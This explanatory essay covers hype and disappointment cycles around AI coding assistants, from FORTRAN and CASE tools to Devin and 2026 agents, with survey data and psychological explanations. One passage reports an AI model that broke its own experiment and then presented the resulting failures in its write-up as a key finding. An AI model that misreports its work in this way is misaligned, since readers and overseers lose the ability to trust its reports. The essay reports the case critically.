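# Enthusiasm and disappointment with AI coding assistants, and how to judge jumps in capability

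## The tools, the pattern and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI coding assistant is software that uses a language model to write, change or explain code on request. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time adding a plausible continuation of what is already there. Code is text too, so a model that can hold a conversation can also write software. Programmers now use these tools routinely. More than 30,000 people took the 2026 edition of the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of assistant users use them daily.

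Opinions of the tools have been less steady. Many programmers start out enthusiastic, become disappointed when they try the assistant on harder work, and sometimes still think poorly of it after its makers have fixed what annoyed them. Opinions can also improve quickly. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of the best-known programmers in AI, called AI agents "slop" and expected it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried some newer ones and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, treats that reversal as typical of a change of mood across the industry that winter.

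### What each kind of assistant leaves to the user

Line completion works inside the editor. It proposes the rest of the line, or the next few lines, and the programmer accepts the proposal with a keystroke or keeps typing. Checking each proposal is a small task, because it is only a few lines long and concerns a problem the programmer already has in mind. But the proposals come all day, and a tired programmer easily misses a wrong variable name in otherwise tidy code.

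With a chat assistant, the programmer describes a problem, perhaps pastes in some code, and gets back an explanation or a longer passage of code. The programmer then has to check whether the answer fits a project that the assistant has seen only in part. For example, the code may call a function that doesn't exist, or the advice may not suit the company's version of the database.

A coding agent carries out a task over many steps, editing files and running programs, with little supervision. If someone asks it to make a report load faster, it searches the project, changes some files, runs the tests, reads the error messages, tries again, and hands back a change that may touch twenty files. The user has usually watched none of this, and reading every line would use up much of the time saved. So the user has to judge the result: whether it does the job, whether the tests check anything, whether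 something else has broken, and whether the agent's account of its work is true. Newcomers tend to forget the last of these. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe giving a pilot experiment to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could return no answer, and its write-up presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test, which anyone who read only the write-up would have believed.

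Many products combine these functions. GitHub Copilot started as line completion and now includes an agent, so an opinion formed on the early product is a poor guide to the current one. The developer and commentator Willison (2026) says agents really took off in 2026. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 66% of AI users work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots. Most of them seem to use AI where checking is easy. 67% generate code in areas they know well and 61% use AI for debugging, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or repair live systems. This fits the survey's answers about trust, where 48% trust the output when they can easily verify it and only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions.

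### The pattern as a claim that evidence could contradict

As a loose story about hype, the pattern is impossible to refute. As a sequence, it is testable:

1. On first use, people estimate the assistant's value higher than measurement would support.
2. After a period of harder use, the same people's estimates fall.
3. The estimate then either settles near the measured value, or stays low even after a new version has removed the faults that caused the fall.

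To test the opening step, a researcher needs an estimate and a measurement from the same moment. Testing the fall requires asking the same people twice. The last step is the hardest to test, because a researcher has to measure the improved tool and also ask people who may never have opened it.

In Stack Overflow's survey, 71% of daily users view AI at least somewhat positively, compared with 62% of all respondents. If heavy use simply led to disappointment, one might expect daily users to be less positive. But people who became disappointed may have stopped using the tools every day, and so no longer count as daily users. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks a researcher observes are not typical of those the researcher wants to understand.

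The fixed low opinion is hard to document for much the same reason. Pawel Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, recalls that with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, "a whole category of things I had written off became possible". Like Karpathy, he went back and tried again. Someone who gave up in 2024 and never returned has little reason to write about it, so the public record probably overrepresents people who changed their minds.

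People can make two separate errors in this sequence. They can overrate a tool, and they can fail to update their opinion of it after it improves. The distinction matters because distrusting every new announcement, the obvious cure for the first error, makes the second more likely.

A possible example of overrating comes from September 2026. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described it as one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". The same month, Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from private code that real businesses use. The best agent, which ran Anthropic's Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored lower. This gap fits the pattern, but it doesn't prove that the newsletter's staff misjudged their own experience. Ten tasks is a small sample, and the staff had used the model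 heavily on their own work, which may have suited it better.

People can fail to update their estimates of AI capability without having had a bad experience with the tools. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, forecast the time horizon of the best models at the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best figure then was about five hours, and her median forecast was 24. By early March a newer model had reached roughly twelve hours, with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. She had no grudge against the tools and followed the data professionally. One possible explanation for such misses is anchoring, the tendency of later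 estimates to stay too close to a starting value. Another is that the older trend was a reasonable guide until the pace changed.

### Capability, usefulness and two words about judgment

Capability is what a system can do under stated test conditions. A car's top speed on an empty track is a capability. Usefulness is the value a tool adds to someone's real work after accounting for checking, correction and cost. For someone who commutes across a crowded city, the car's usefulness depends on traffic, fuel and parking, and its top speed hardly matters.

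A coding assistant can become more capable without becoming much more useful, because much office work has to reach a threshold of quality before it is acceptable. Hong and colleagues gave leading models tasks that the staff of Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, and graded the output as they would a colleague's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work, and someone would have had to find and fix the faults. One task, however, had already dropped out of the test. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch now partly automates that step. A small gain in capability that crosses the threshold can therefore change someone's working day more than a large gain below it. Users who judge progress only by usefulness will tend to notice it late and suddenly.

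Time horizons show how wide the gap can be. They measure capability on tasks that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as self-contained and well-specified, and the people METR timed for comparison knew about as much about the project as a new hire would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons of this kind with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. He extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models of September 2026. By his estimate, that is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own work, which would therefore be about twelve minutes. He reconstructed the larger number from a general index of test scores, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But even if he overstates it tenfold, a manager who planned staffing from the test figure would be badly wrong.

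The other two terms concern the person using the AI. A speed-up is the change in the time a given task needs when AI is allowed, and the perception gap is the difference between the speed-up people believe they had and the one measured. For example, a driver who avoids a traffic jam by taking side streets may feel, because the car keeps moving, that the detour saved five minutes. If the main road would have been five minutes quicker, the perception gap is ten minutes. The term matters here because of a trial that METR ran in 2025, in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

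Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one turns out to be right. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Good calibration about a coding agent is hard because its success rate can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks of around two hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore doesn't necessarily have an even chance on any given two-hour task. A user who had mostly seen tasks on which the agent always succeeded, or always failed, would have formed a firm opinion from plenty of experience and been wrong about the tool as a whole.

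### The tool, the tasks and the standard

When a programmer reports that an assistant has become better or worse, any of three things may have changed: the tool, the tasks people give it, or the standard they use to judge the result.

People usually think of changes in the tool, such as a new model or an update to the software around it. Changes in the tasks are easier to miss, and they can reverse the apparent direction of progress. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and its user gives it eight easy tasks for every two hard ones. The user sees it succeed 80% of the time. A better version then succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 55% of hard ones. Encouraged, the user now gives it two easy tasks for every eight hard ones, and the overall success rate drops to 63% even though the agent has improved on both kinds of task.

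Something like this shift in tasks is happening in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports that agents inside the company were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Later OpenAI figures, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are grouped by task length to make the comparison fairer. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise may come from users choosing tasks better. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but at only 25% of assignments to write the code that runs finished models for users, so someone who switched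 from the first kind of work to the second could easily conclude that the agent had suddenly become much worse.

Testing every new model on the same tasks can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than its Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses, and that the difference appears on difficult, complex or long work. If he is right, a user who tries each new model on the same small chores will accurately report no progress on them but miss the improvement on harder work.

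The standard people use to judge models also changes. Wiblin points out that GPT-5, in 2025, was exactly on the existing trend in capability, but the public considered it a flop because they expected more than the trend implied. The verdict on a model also depends on which standard one picks. Epoch tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work tasks, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard for Epoch's employees. Two of them nonetheless lead Epoch's index of AI capability, which compares models with one another.

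### Coding agents in late 2026

The coding assistants that disappointed people in 2025 were much weaker than today's. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) showed that by June 2026 agents could rebuild entire programs without access to the original source code. On 9 November METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks where success can be checked automatically. METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites press accounts of that update, according to which models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6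 months. Models still lag on work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Agents also don't work alone for long on hard jobs inside companies. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks equivalent to four to eight hours of human work needed at least one intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security).

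### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomised experiment assigns tools by chance, so enthusiasts cannot all choose the same one. METR's recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and eight hours to make one program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a measured speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model was better for that task. However, the pilot covered only one task and compared only the two models, so it does not measure the speed-up over working without AI.

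Researchers who follow the same programmers or projects for months can see the order in which opinions and results change, though they often cannot tell whether a change came from a better tool or a more practised user. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, allow a fair comparison between versions of a tool, but only of their capability. Old forecasts with dates and numbers show how far off informed people were, and in which direction. A personal account like Karpathy's shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

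Surveys reach far more people than any of these, and they record opinion. Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents in 2026 had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. The 87% includes the 16% who trust it only for low-risk work. The rise could come from better tools, from users who have learned where to apply them, or from people who now have a lower standard for what they call "trust". We can't distinguish these explanations from the percentages alone.

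## Earlier periods of enthusiasm, from automatic programming to coding agents

Claims that a machine will do the programmer's work are almost as old as programming. Parnas (1985) recounts in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that Saul Gorn wrote a paper in the 1940s concluding that "automatic programming" was feasible. Programmers at the time punched holes in paper tape, and Gorn meant a program that would punch the right holes when someone typed a short code such as CLA. Such programs soon existed, and nobody today would call using one automatic programming. Whether enthusiasm and disappointment recur depends on how later tools turned out.

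### Compilers and "automatic programming"

By the early 1950s, "automatic programming" covered systems that let people write in a language easier than machine instructions. John Backus led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, the first such language to come into wide use. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that the earlier systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, but some of their promoters credited them with "almost human abilities" to understand what the user needed. The systems actually did clerical work, were hard to use and had many exceptions. By 1954 most programmers had concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming.

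FORTRAN's first audience was therefore already disappointed, but IBM still predicted in its preliminary report (1954) that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". According to the report, of every dollar spent on solving an average problem, less than 25 cents went on analysis and programming, more than 25 on staff time for coding and debugging, about 25 on computer time for debugging, and about 25 on running the finished program. Without coding and debugging, the cost would fall by more than half. IBM also promised that the programs would run about as fast as hand-written ones, a claim that Backus later said rested more on faith than on knowledge.

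IBM sent FORTRAN to customers in April 1957. A year later, a survey of 26 sites with an IBM 704, the computer FORTRAN ran on, found that over half used it for more than half of their problems. By the autumn of 1958 it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for those computers. Programmers still had to debug. Whether FORTRAN eliminated coding depends on what "coding" means. IBM listed it separately from "analysis and programming", so it seems to have meant turning a worked-out procedure into machine instructions, and FORTRAN did take over much of that. Programmers then wrote FORTRAN instead, and a later tool could promise to eliminate that work too. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) had already expressed a grander hope, that the 704 could "code problems for itself" as well as human coders, but without their errors.

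The scepticism of 1954 was reasonable, and it faded quickly once the complete FORTRAN system began to produce programs. Most 704 sites had shown little interest while IBM was building it, but interest then grew. It probably helped that the main objection was about speed, which anyone with a 704 could check by timing a program.

### Fourth-generation languages and CASE tools

By the early 1980s, languages like FORTRAN and its business counterpart COBOL seemed laborious too. A fourth-generation language (4GL) lets someone describe the report or database query they want and leaves most of the steps to the software. Willison's *Application development without programmers* quotes the preface of James Martin's 1982 book of the same name. Martin reasoned that computers had become cheaper than people, so most computers would in future have to work at least partly without programmers.

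Early evidence for fourth-generation languages (4GLs) looked excellent. Green (1984), in *Productivity in the Forth Generation*, reported that productivity was rising severalfold, but based this on six success stories, which can explain why something worked but not how often it does. Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, built solutions in COBOL and in two 4GL products. Both 4GL versions needed less code, but the COBOL version clearly performed better. It took longer to develop than one 4GL version and less time than the other. Mresse (1988), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, objected to the experimental set-up. Misra and Jalics replied that they had never suggested 4GLs were unnecessary. Another study from those years found that a 4GL cut the effort to between a quarter and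 a fifth. The products differed so much that a buyer would have learned little from an average result, and even less from knowing that a product was called a 4GL.

INPUT's market research report *Fourth Generation Languages* (1985) has a section headed "Overrating and Undervaluing", a phrase that fits most of this history. Fourth-generation languages (4GLs) didn't eliminate programmers, but they stayed in use. A 1998 survey by Glass and Howard, summarised in Pfleeger (1998), put 4GLs among the top technologies in practice, long after the excitement had faded. Martin's larger prediction also came partly true, but through spreadsheets. By 1986 many office workers, including plenty who couldn't program, were using them for jobs that had once needed a custom program.

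Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) did worse. These tools helped with tasks other than writing code, such as drawing and checking a system's design, and some could also generate code from the design. According to one study cited by Kemerer (1992), a year after their introduction, 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used.

Yet the tools seem to have been worth something. *The Realities of Software Technology Payoffs*, a review of the research on seven such improvements, includes a CASE study in which costs rose during design and fell later, for a net saving of 9%. In an opinion survey, users and their managers put the productivity benefit at around 10%. Another study found much larger gains on two projects. Kemerer thinks the learning curve was part of the trouble, because productivity drops while people learn a tool,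 and a manager who expects an immediate gain may mistake the drop for the final result. If so, some of the disappointment was premature. But even patient users seem mostly to have found modest gains, and buyers had expected much more than 10%. Interest kept declining through the 1990s, with no sign of a recovery.

### Parnas and Brooks on why breakthroughs were unlikely

Parnas submitted his essays with his resignation from a panel that advised the US government on software for missile defence. Someone always seemed to be telling him that automatic programming would solve the software problem. He thought the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. Parnas argued that a user who has to describe the method of solution is still programming. If the user describes only the desired result, the computer has to find a method,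 and the resulting programs were usually "woefully inefficient". People also make mistakes in specifications, as they do in programs.

A year later Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, turned this sort of doubt into a general argument. He divided the difficulty of software into essence, which is working out precisely what the program should be, and accidents, which come from how it is expressed, such as clumsy languages and slow machines. If accidents make up a share *a* of all the work, a tool that eliminates them speeds up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Eliminating them only doubles productivity if they are half the work. A tenfold gain requires them to be nine-tenths of it, and Brooks doubted that they still were. The first high-level languages had already removed the largest part of them, which most observers thought had raised productivity at least fivefold.

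He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, and the prediction held up well. The studies in the *Payoffs* review mostly found gains of 5% to 70%, with an average of about 20% to 25%. These gains were respectable, but much smaller than the orders of magnitude vendors had talked about.

Neither argument applies unchanged to the agents of 2026. A user can now describe a result in English and let the agent find the method, which Parnas thought impractical for demanding systems. Brooks dismissed the AI of his day because the hard part of software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it", but agents now do some of that deciding when they propose, try out and revise designs. His formula still works if *a* stands for the share of work that an agent can take over, less the checking it creates. The formula doesn't give the size of that share,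 which has clearly grown. The point about faulty specifications applies better to today's agents, because an agent can follow a user's request exactly and still produce the wrong software.

### From Copilot to Devin

GitHub Copilot, first released as a preview in 2021, started as line completion, so the claims made for it were fairly modest. Researchers later tested it in controlled experiments with mixed results, and it became an ordinary workplace tool.

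Auto-GPT, a free program released in the spring of 2023, ran GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a loop. The user typed in a goal. The model wrote a plan, carried out a step such as a web search, read the result and chose the next step, with little or no human help. Enthusiasts imagined it running small businesses. People who gave it real jobs found that it repeated itself, lost track of the goal and ran up a bill. Interest faded within months, but today's coding agents use much the same loop with far better models.

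The start-up Cognition launched Devin in March 2024. Its chief executive's announcement, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), described "a tireless, skilled teammate" for tasks that involve thousands of decisions. A video appeared to show Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. According to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations* (2025), the programmer Carl Brown checked that job and did it himself in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed. Parnas had complained about such demonstrations in 1985. When he looked closely at AI programs, he found that they behaved spectacularly on the cases they could handle, and that their developers left the other cases to future researchers.

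The most useful test came from Answer.AI, a small research company whose staff wanted Devin to work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Whitaker, Flath and Husain, 2025) lists all twenty tasks the team tried. Devin succeeded at three and failed at fourteen, and the other three were inconclusive. The first task was to move data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation, guided its user through the settings and delivered a working script. In another early success, it built a tracker for the positions of planets while a team member directed the work entirely from his phone. The third success was a research task in which the code was not quite right but still helpful.

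The first two tasks both succeeded, which would have had less than a 2% chance of happening if those three successes had fallen at random among the twenty tasks. So the team probably began, without meaning to, with the kind of job that suited Devin. Afterwards they couldn't find a pattern that would predict success. There may be one in their table, where none of the nine tasks that involved existing code clearly succeeded, but with so few tasks that could easily be chance.

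The failures also took up a lot of time. Devin spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way the hosting service didn't support. One team member worked on a feature with Devin for several hours, gave up, and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. Isaac Flath recalled "initial excitement at how close it was", then growing frustration as he had to change more and more, until he would have been better off starting from scratch. Accounts of one person going from enthusiasm to disappointment within a month, as he did, are rare in this literature.

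Cognition had reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults and requests from public software projects. That was about three times the previous best, but Devin still failed about six times out of seven. In Answer.AI's tests it succeeded at three tasks out of twenty, or 15%. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks were quite different and Devin had presumably changed in the meantime. Still, anyone who had taken the benchmark figure literally would have expected roughly what Answer.AI found, but people got excited about the video and the threefold improvement instead.

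Disappointment with Devin didn't always last. An engineer at Liquid AI, tuliren (2024), in *Testing Devin*, gave it ten tasks in December 2024 and spent $212 for one full success and one partial one. Four months later tuliren (2025), in *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, was paying $500 a month for personal use, called it a good investment, and compared it to having three to five interns per engineer. In the same post, tuliren complained that AI still fails as soon as a task becomes slightly more complex. Tuliren therefore found Devin much more useful than before but hardly more capable. The most likely reason is that tuliren had found a better way to use it, giving it several jobs at once, up to the number that one person could finish off afterwards. Devin also improved, according to its maker, Cognition, whose *Devin annual performance review 2025* (2025) reports that the rate at which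 teams accepted Devin's code changes had doubled in a year.

### Karpathy and the change of mood about agents

Andrej Karpathy's earlier statements change how his reversal in the winter of 2025–26 looks. In February 2025 he posted about what he called "vibe coding", in which he told the model what he wanted, accepted its changes without reading them, and pasted error messages back in until the program worked. He thought this wasn't bad for throwaway weekend projects. As the phrase spread, many people dropped that qualification and applied the term to software they meant to sell.

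Nobody could test vibe coding as a single product, but Brooks had already described what it is good at. He wrote that a prototype handles the main path through a task and usually ignores invalid input and other exceptions. He had also noticed in his classes that enthusiasm jumps when a first version runs, "even a simple one". With vibe coding, a first version can run within minutes, and the exceptions turn up when other people start using the program. The practice has lasted, and it suits prototypes.

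In October 2025, Karpathy called agents "slop" and said the excitement about them was exaggerated. By then he was doing a different kind of work. He had just written nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot from scratch, and had found agents little help with such unusual code. That criticism is consistent with liking AI for weekend projects. He also said agents needed another decade, but he was judging them by a demanding standard, whether they could work like an employee. Enthusiasm was generally low at the time too, a couple of months after GPT-5's poor reception.

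*AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* quotes Karpathy as saying that agents "crossed some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". He said the share of his code written by agents rose from about 20% in November to about 80% in December. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also spoke of a sudden improvement since December, though he had a product to sell. Stripe was reportedly accepting more than 1,000 changes a week from agents. That figure doesn't show how much work each change saved, but a payments company has reason to be careful about what it accepts.

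Measurements also support this. METR's time horizon for the best models more than doubled in early 2026, which is hard to attribute to fashion even with the wide margin of error. Karpathy's low opinion in October had been fair for the work he was doing, and he changed his mind within about two months. He was unusually well placed to do so because trying new models is almost his job.

### The hype cycle and the technologies it leaves out

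The best-known description of this pattern is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn of the research and advisory company Gartner introduced in 1995. Expectations of a new technology climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", recover along a "slope of enlightenment" and level off on a "plateau of productivity". Fenn later called it "an observation we were seeing with technology" in an interview quoted in Marketoonist's *Metaverse Hype Cycle* (2022). Gartner now says that the cycle often takes three to five years, and that some innovations "fall off along the way".

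Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of Gartner's hype cycle charts to see how well their predictions had held up. The answer was "Not that well", according to the announcement of his review, Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*. *Worth Reading* (2020) lists some of his conclusions: many technologies died, others made progress while getting little attention, and the charts missed major technologies even as these were becoming mainstream. The writer David Gerard adds that smartphones first appeared on the chart in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, without ever having had a peak. He also objects that no empirical studies support the curve.

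Academic critics have found similar problems with Gartner's hype cycle. Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer scrutinised the approach in 2010. In 2016, Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert looked for the cycle in Gartner's own records of technologies and found inconsistencies.

The critics show that the record is selective. When a failed technology disappears from the next year's chart, the ones that remain increasingly look like a series of recoveries. There is also little story to tell about a technology that never had a peak. But the critics studied charts, not people's memories, so their work can't show whether people remember only the technologies that fit the curve.

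The programming tools in this history fit the curve unevenly. CASE had the peak and the trough but no recovery. Fourth-generation languages fit fairly closely, with inflated claims and then a long useful life. Scepticism about FORTRAN came from older systems, and use grew quickly once the product worked. Whether Auto-GPT fits depends on what one follows, since the program faded but the loop inside it is now very widely used. The curve is very hard to refute because one can nearly always save it by switching from a product to the idea behind it, or back. All of these tools are famous partly because people made large claims for them, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often large claims come first.

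The hype cycle also describes a crowd's expectations, which can fall without anyone becoming disappointed. If enthusiasts try a tool first and more cautious people follow, the average opinion drops. Flath, tuliren and Karpathy, however, did change their minds. Flath's opinion fell over a month. Karpathy and tuliren both thought better of agents after a poor start, though tuliren still found Devin bad at anything complex. Karpathy believed that the agents themselves had improved.

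## Why first impressions run high and later ones fall

Isaac Flath's opinion of Devin fell within a month, though Devin probably didn't get much worse in that time. The jobs he gave it may have become harder, his expectations may have been too high, or a few bad failures may have outweighed the early successes. Researchers in psychology, marketing, education and economics have described mechanisms that could cause a fall like his, most of them before coding assistants existed. The researchers disagree about whether the early or the later impression was mistaken, and about whether the later one should recover.

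### Harder tasks

People tend to try a new assistant on something small, where the code is fresh and nothing else depends on the result. If that goes well, they take it to their real work, which is often a large codebase with many unwritten rules.

A shift like this can hide an improvement in a tool or make an unchanged tool seem worse. Suppose a tool succeeds on 90% of small, fresh tasks and 40% of tasks in a large old codebase. In the first weeks, 80% of the user's tasks are small and fresh, so the overall success rate is 80%. A few months later, only 30% of the tasks are small and fresh, so the rate falls to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. The tool now fails on almost one task in two, up from one in five. The user remembers both periods correctly but wrongly concludes that the tool has deteriorated.

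Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, tracked the trust of 71 computer science students as they went from trying GitHub Copilot in a lecture to using it on a large codebase. About half had never used Copilot, and 87% had never used it on a large codebase. The lecture included demonstrations and a short exercise. The students then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to IDLE, a program editor with about 23,500 lines of code. After the lecture, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% reported a rise since the lecture and 37% a fall. Of the students whose trust fell during the project, 31% complained that Copilot couldn't find the right place in the code, a problem that rarely arises in a small new program.

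However, only 14 of the 71 students gained trust after the lecture and then lost some during the project, while 17 gained trust both times. Average overall trust rose slightly from one survey to the next. The instructor had deliberately shown some of Copilot's mistakes, which may have kept early expectations reasonable. Since no group of students spent the ten days on small tasks, the study can't separate the effect of harder work from that of longer use.

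### Selected demonstrations

If a tool succeeds on 40% of attempts, someone who makes five attempts and publishes the best one will have a success to show about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). A viewer who tries the same thing once has a 60% chance of failing.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Coding agents don't quite behave like that, because they succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. Repeating a task five times doesn't help if the agent always fails it. But whoever prepares the demonstration can also choose the task, and so can show a success almost every time. This selection can happen without dishonesty, because users share the results that impressed them and rarely post ordinary failures.

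Users can also select a flattering sample for themselves. An outstanding performance is partly luck, so the next one will usually be closer to the person's average, which is called regression toward the mean. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually landed worse after being praised for an exceptionally smooth landing, and who mistakenly blamed the praise. Similarly, a programmer who buys a subscription on the day an agent does something astonishing will probably see worse results the following week, and may look for a cause when there is none.

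Selected demonstrations should cause disappointment at the first attempt or soon after, so they are a poor explanation for why someone would be happy with a tool for two months and then lose faith in it.

### Novelty, and ease mistaken for speed

A novelty effect is a change in behaviour or opinion that a tool causes by being new and that fades with use. In 1983 the education researcher Richard Clark reviewed studies comparing computers with ordinary teaching, and noted that the computers' advantage was smaller in longer studies. He attributed this to students paying more attention to an unfamiliar medium. If he was right, novelty can improve results as well as opinions. For example, a programmer curious about an assistant may write more careful requests in the first week than in the tenth.

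An assistant can also make a task feel easier without making it faster. Suppose a function takes 30 minutes of concentrated work to write by hand. With an assistant, the programmer spends 5 minutes writing the request, 12 minutes waiting, and 20 minutes reading and repairing the answer. The total is 37 minutes, but only 25 of them felt like work, so the programmer may sincerely report having saved time. The perception gap in METR's 2025 trial is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because people can misjudge time for other reasons.

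People were misjudging the speed of computer tools long before AI. Bruce Tognazzini, an early interface designer at Apple, wrote in 1989 that people in the company's tests consistently thought keyboard commands were faster than the mouse, although the mouse was consistently faster when timed. He published few details. He suspected that choosing a command absorbed people so much that they didn't notice the time it took. The feeling of speed therefore probably depends on where people's attention goes rather than on how easy the task is, and an assistant that demanded constant small decisions might also feel fast.

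Enthusiasm that comes from novelty should wear off by itself, and a new release should revive it for a while even if the release is no better. But programmers who think they are faster because the work feels easier can stay mistaken for years, since the work goes on feeling easy and few of them time themselves. Ease therefore explains a high first impression better than a later fall. A programmer who ends the day less tired has still gained from the tool, even if it saved no time.

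### Expectations as the standard

In 1980 the marketing researcher Richard Oliver published *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, based on surveys of people before and after a flu vaccination programme in the United States. He found that satisfaction depended on what people had expected and on whether the experience turned out better or worse than that, which researchers call disconfirmation. In the example above, where the tool succeeds on 55% of the later tasks, a user who expected 80% is disappointed and one who expected 40% is pleased.

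Anol Bhattacherjee applied the idea to software in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001), a survey of online banking customers. Customers whose expectations the service had met were more satisfied and found it more useful. Satisfaction was the best predictor of whether they intended to keep using it. This suggests that overhyping a coding tool at launch can drive away users who would have been content with it if they had expected less. Such overhyping may partly explain GPT-5's poor reception.

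If disconfirmation were the only cause of disappointment, the disappointment would usually correct itself among people who kept using the tool. They would lower their expectations, the next month's results would match them, and satisfaction would recover without any change in the tool. Someone who cancelled in the bad month would still remember the tool that way. Oliver's model also complicates the advice to promise little, because in his data high expectations by themselves raised satisfaction somewhat.

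### Trust and visible errors

After seeing a machine make mistakes, people may trust it less than they should. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust even when the aid didn't deserve it.

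In the first study in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and predicted how well past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw how the model did on 15 students, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

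Seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People's confidence in their own predictions barely changed when they saw their own errors, which were larger than the model's. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. The effect persisted in two further studies with a different task, where the model's errors were only about half as large as people's. Across all five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of predictions saw that the model's were better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

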